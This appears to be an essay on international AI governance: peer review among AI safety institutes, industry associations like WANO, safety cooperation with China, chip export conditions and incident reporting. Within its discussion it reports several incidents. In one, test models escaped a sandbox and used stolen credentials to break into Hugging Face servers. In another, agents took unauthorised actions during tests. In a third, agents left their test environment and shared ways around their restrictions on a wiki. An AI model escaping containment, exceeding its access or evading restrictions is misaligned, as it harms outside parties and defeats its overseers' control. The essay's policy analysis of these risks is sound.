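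Peer review depends on a common standard, such as the reference levels of Western Europe's nuclear regulators, that is precise enough for reviewers to identify where a country falls short. The AI institutes could start with their July 2026 guidance on automated tests. Each could grade its recent work against the guidance and let the others challenge the grades. This would cost little and need no new law. It would show how well governments test models, but reveal little about how well companies control them, because most institutes have no right to inspect companies' files.

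*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers a more formal route, in which institutes would take what their testers learn to the bodies that write international standards. Governments could then refer to those standards in laws and contracts. The main drawback is that experts who spend years on a committee have less time to test models.

The main weakness of such standards is that they are slow to change. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) expected an international body that set AI safety standards to struggle to keep up with quickly changing risks, define its scope and persuade countries to take part. Rules for how to run and report a test should last longer than a pass mark for a particular danger, but a company could follow them fully and still release a dangerous model.

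Joint review suits AI better than reactors in one respect. A reactor has to fit its site, while a company usually sells the same AI model everywhere, so one country's test results should apply in another. Institutes could divide the work, with one testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks and another testing whether it can help with biological weapons. They would have to work faster than nuclear regulators. Britain's assessment of the BWRX-300 reactor took about 23 months, and an AI company might replace the model under review in that time.

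The manufacturer also needed a licence from the nuclear regulators. An institute that cannot delay a release gets only as much time as the company allows. A short joint review could still be worthwhile if it found faults that the company then fixed, as the British and American institutes have done at Anthropic.

### Do AI companies suffer from each other's accidents?

Ding and Li think industry peer pressure worked in nuclear power because operators shared a reputation. AI companies may share one too, and several incidents in 2026 provide some evidence that they do.

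In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment. The models used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to get information they needed for their task. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quotes an executive who expected the incident to put pressure on OpenAI's competitors as well. Nate Soares, a prominent critic of AI development, took it as a warning against making AI any smarter.

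In August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken 19 unauthorised actions during its tests, with no known harm. Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, presented this in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* as evidence that increasingly capable systems are hard to control, rather than as a failing of two companies.

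In September the news site Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents. The technology writer Michael Parekh called this a problem for the whole industry. Some proposed remedies would also apply to every company. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) reports growing support for making AI companies pay for harm their products cause, even if the companies were careful.

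Commentators often treat AI companies as a group, and *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers* (Trent, 2026) argues that the public does too. Stronger evidence would be a loss of customers or revenue at OpenAI's competitors after the Hugging Face break-in, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Competition also makes AI companies less likely to help one another. Nuclear operators in France and Japan sell electricity to different people, so neither loses sales by helping the other, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for many of the same customers. Suppose two AI companies have 100 customers each, and one has an accident. Five customers of each company give up AI altogether, and another 20 leave the company at fault for its rival. The rival ends up with 115 customers, so it gains from the accident even though the industry's reputation has suffered.

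Large companies might also respond to a bad shared reputation by shutting out weaker ones. Bolt (2026), in *AI Experts Say That the ‘Rogue AI’ Scare Was Overblown*, writes that big AI companies benefit from regulation. If they can afford rules that smaller developers can't, they have a reason to press for those rules instead of helping others become safer. They would then act more like a certification club than like WANO, the nuclear operators' association.

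In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, Ding said that no AI accident had yet been connected to a severe loss of life, which has historically been the main trigger for new safety bodies such as WANO. AI companies may therefore feel too little pressure to create a similar association.

If they did create one, confidentiality would be useful. Ding found that companies are more willing to share bad safety data when only their peers will see it. קאהאן (2026), in *ה-AI יצא משליטה, OpenAI ידעה*, reports that in an earlier incident, thousands of OpenAI agents left their test environment and turned a German wiki into a message board, where for weeks they shared ways around their restrictions. OpenAI knew, but the public found out only months later. A confidential warning could have led other companies to check their own test environments sooner. It would not have informed the public, so companies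 should also have to report the most serious cases to a government.

An association would be most useful if it included Chinese developers, as WANO included Chinese nuclear plants. There is some basis for expecting them to take part. In December 2024, 17 major Chinese AI companies signed safety commitments that largely resembled those of companies elsewhere, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* But American companies would have to help direct competitors in a country the US government treats as a rival.

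### How much safety help can a rival have?

Rivals have shared security methods when they could explain them without revealing secrets, or when their engineers had worked together long enough to avoid doing so by accident. AI often fails to meet the first condition because the same method can make a model both safer and more useful. RAND gives three examples:

- Developers can train a model to give answers that people rate highly. This can teach it to respect freedom, or to follow the Chinese Communist Party's ideology.
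- A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also serve as training material for them.
- Research into how models work internally is meant to make them easier to trust, but in a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs.

RAND therefore suggests limiting American exchanges with China to less technical subjects, such as risk management, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute. The two sides could also discuss "red lines", meaning AI abilities or behaviour that should cause serious concern. These talks would carry little risk, and the experts would get to know one another, which could make closer cooperation possible in an emergency. The main drawback would be the time officials spend on them, although RAND warns that better risk management might also encourage China to use AI in more dangerous settings.

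American officials could also learn from China's experience with incident reporting, which all three of its AI regulations required in some form as of January 2025. China might find a two-way exchange easier to accept, given the dispute over whether its weapons scientists' work with American laboratories had benefited both sides.

Talks limited to procedures don't show whether anyone follows them, and they leave out technical help that may be urgent. If a Chinese company's agents kept escaping from their test environment, its engineers would need to know how to contain them. RAND argues that even if Chinese researchers would discover most American methods anyway, a lead of even a few months could be valuable. That is a good reason to withhold a method that makes models more capable, but a weaker reason to withhold one that mainly stops agents from escaping or criminals from stealing a model.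 It would therefore be better to judge each method separately than to rule out all technical subjects.

Governments may still hesitate to help each other protect AI models from theft, because each might want its own spies to be able to steal the other's models. They are more likely to cooperate against thieves they both fear, such as terrorists.

Arms control offers one way to inspect while revealing little sensitive information. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* mentions an arrangement for observation flights in which the observed country can supply the aircraft. An AI company could similarly let foreign testers work on its own computers, so that it would not have to hand over the model. The testers would then need a way to confirm that they were testing the right model.

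### Should trade depend on AI safety?

Making market access conditional on safety worked in aviation because foreign airlines wanted to fly to the United States, their governments had already accepted the standard, and a small team could check compliance in a week. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a similar system for AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies, checking whether each had adopted minimum safety rules and could enforce them. Certified countries would then ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

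The proposal is designed to avoid several problems that regulators have met elsewhere. Countries often pass rules that they don't enforce, so Trager and colleagues suggest looking at results as well as laws. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, does this with a list of 11 outcomes. Countries may also fear that foreign inspectors will steal their companies' secrets, so national regulators would normally deal with the companies. The proposed organisation could do the monitoring for countries that wanted it to.

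Another common problem is that each government hopes to leave the work of enforcing a ban to others. Under one version of the plan, a country that failed to enforce the bans could lose its own certificate, which would give it a direct reason to enforce them.

But the import bans could be very costly. A customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car whether a Chinese model helped to design its brakes, so manufacturers would have to trace every use of AI by their suppliers. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to adapt.

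Trager and colleagues also make their plan conditional on agreement about minimum standards, which governments still lack. Even with a standard, the threat would be weakest against the two main AI powers, the United States and China. The United States could freeze Mexican airlines' routes with little harm to itself, but countries that cut themselves off from American or Chinese AI would lose products that many of their own companies use, and could expect retaliation. Trager and colleagues say a small group of countries could start first and admit others later. If the group included only one of the two main powers, the other might see it as a hostile alliance.

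Chips are easier to control than software. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that only countries with certified rules for advanced AI should be able to import the most advanced chips. According to Belfield, each type of product controlled by the main group of nuclear suppliers has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. AI therefore depends on physical equipment that is even harder to buy elsewhere than nuclear equipment, which is the opposite of what critics of the nuclear comparison argue.

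The plan works only while advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips. Belfield accepts that it would be much less attractive if better methods greatly reduced the number needed, or if developers could spread training across many sites. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 100 in four years. Chip controls might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but could not stop it permanently.

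A threat to withhold chips must also give the other side a way to regain access. Mexico knew that it could regain its aviation rating by fixing its regulator. The United States restricts chip sales to China partly to keep its lead in AI, so China might meet every safety condition and still not receive the chips. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mainly by Chinese institutions, criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking and calls for a system centred on the United Nations. China is also finding ways to develop AI with limited computing power, as Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. China will concede less for American chips as these efforts succeed.

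Conditions on individual companies are more practical than conditions on countries. A regulator can identify the company, test its model and fine it, as the EU's AI Office now can. The regulator does not need to judge a foreign government or trace AI through every car's supply chain.

### A hypothetical example: reporting serious incidents

Suppose country A wants country B to make its AI companies report serious incidents within three days, and wants B's government to pass on any report of an incident that affects people elsewhere. A has a large market and a capable AI safety institute, and B is home to two leading developers.

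The two countries first have to agree on which incidents count as serious. Suppose B's companies record 20,000 unexpected actions by agents in a year. If an official spends an hour on each, B needs about 12 full-time staff just to read the reports. The rule could instead cover only cases in which an agent enters an outside computer without permission, someone steals a model's weights, or a person is harmed. Ortega, whose work Hatz reviews, recommends that developers decide in advance which events they will report, so they don't have to argue about it during a crisis.

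| Method | What A has to do | What B gains | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange and assistance | Share its own incident reports and help B design a system | Early warnings and practical experience | B adopts a rule and its companies file reports |
| Peer review | Let B's experts examine A's system too | Outside support for more staff or a better law | A later visit confirms that B has fixed the gaps |
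| Joint review | Investigate an incident with B and share technical evidence | Help from A's specialists | Both agree on the cause and the developer fixes it |
| Market-access condition | Apply the rule to every company and be ready to exclude some | Continued sales in A | B's companies report incidents that A would otherwise have missed |
| Security sharing | Set up a protected channel and limit who sees the details | Warnings about thefts and attacks | B reports an embarrassing case in time for A to act |
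| Industry peer pressure | Let companies compare failures in confidence | Lessons from other companies' mistakes | Companies fix shared faults and tell governments about the worst |

As with aviation incidents, the number of reports would be a poor measure of success, because it depends partly on how honest companies are. The World Internet Conference says documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but this alone doesn't show how much of the increase came from wider use of AI or closer attention to it.

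A better measure would start with incidents discovered by outsiders, such as victims or independent researchers. A could then check how many of them B's companies had already reported. If outsiders found 20 incidents in the year before the rule and 20 in the year after, and the companies had reported five on time in the first year and 15 in the second, the share reported on time would have risen from 25 to 75 per cent. That would be good evidence that practice had changed, as long as outsiders searched equally hard in both years.

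A should also let B choose how to get its companies to report. American aviation protects people who report mistakes from punishment, to encourage reporting. Ding told Schmidt Sciences that staff in China feared punishment for reporting, and that China instead increased the penalties for failing to report. If A insisted on its own approach, B might reject a rule that it could have enforced in another way.

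**If A has no such rule at home,** it can hardly make reporting a condition of access for B's companies. B would say that A was protecting its own industry, especially if A's companies had caused the best-known incidents. The FAA could assess Mexico against standards that the United States had also accepted. A could still offer to exchange information, and might learn more than B did if B already had a reporting system. But A would have a much stronger case if it first passed a rule for its own developers and published some results. It could start by requiring reports in its government's contracts with AI companies.

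If B's models are openly downloadable, B's companies can report what happens in training, in testing and on their own computers, but they can't see what happens to copies that other people run. Even if A stopped B's companies from selling services in its market, people in A would still have the models. A would therefore need its own law requiring large users and companies that rent out computing power to report incidents involving any model, wherever it came from.

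B's developers could still help by warning the public about a fault and releasing a corrected version, but they could not recall the old copies. A could measure success by how quickly its large users replaced the faulty version. It could also make the developers pay for any harm the copies caused, but Kahn warns that strict liability could reduce the development of open models. A would then lose some cheap and useful AI, and the copies people had already downloaded would keep running.
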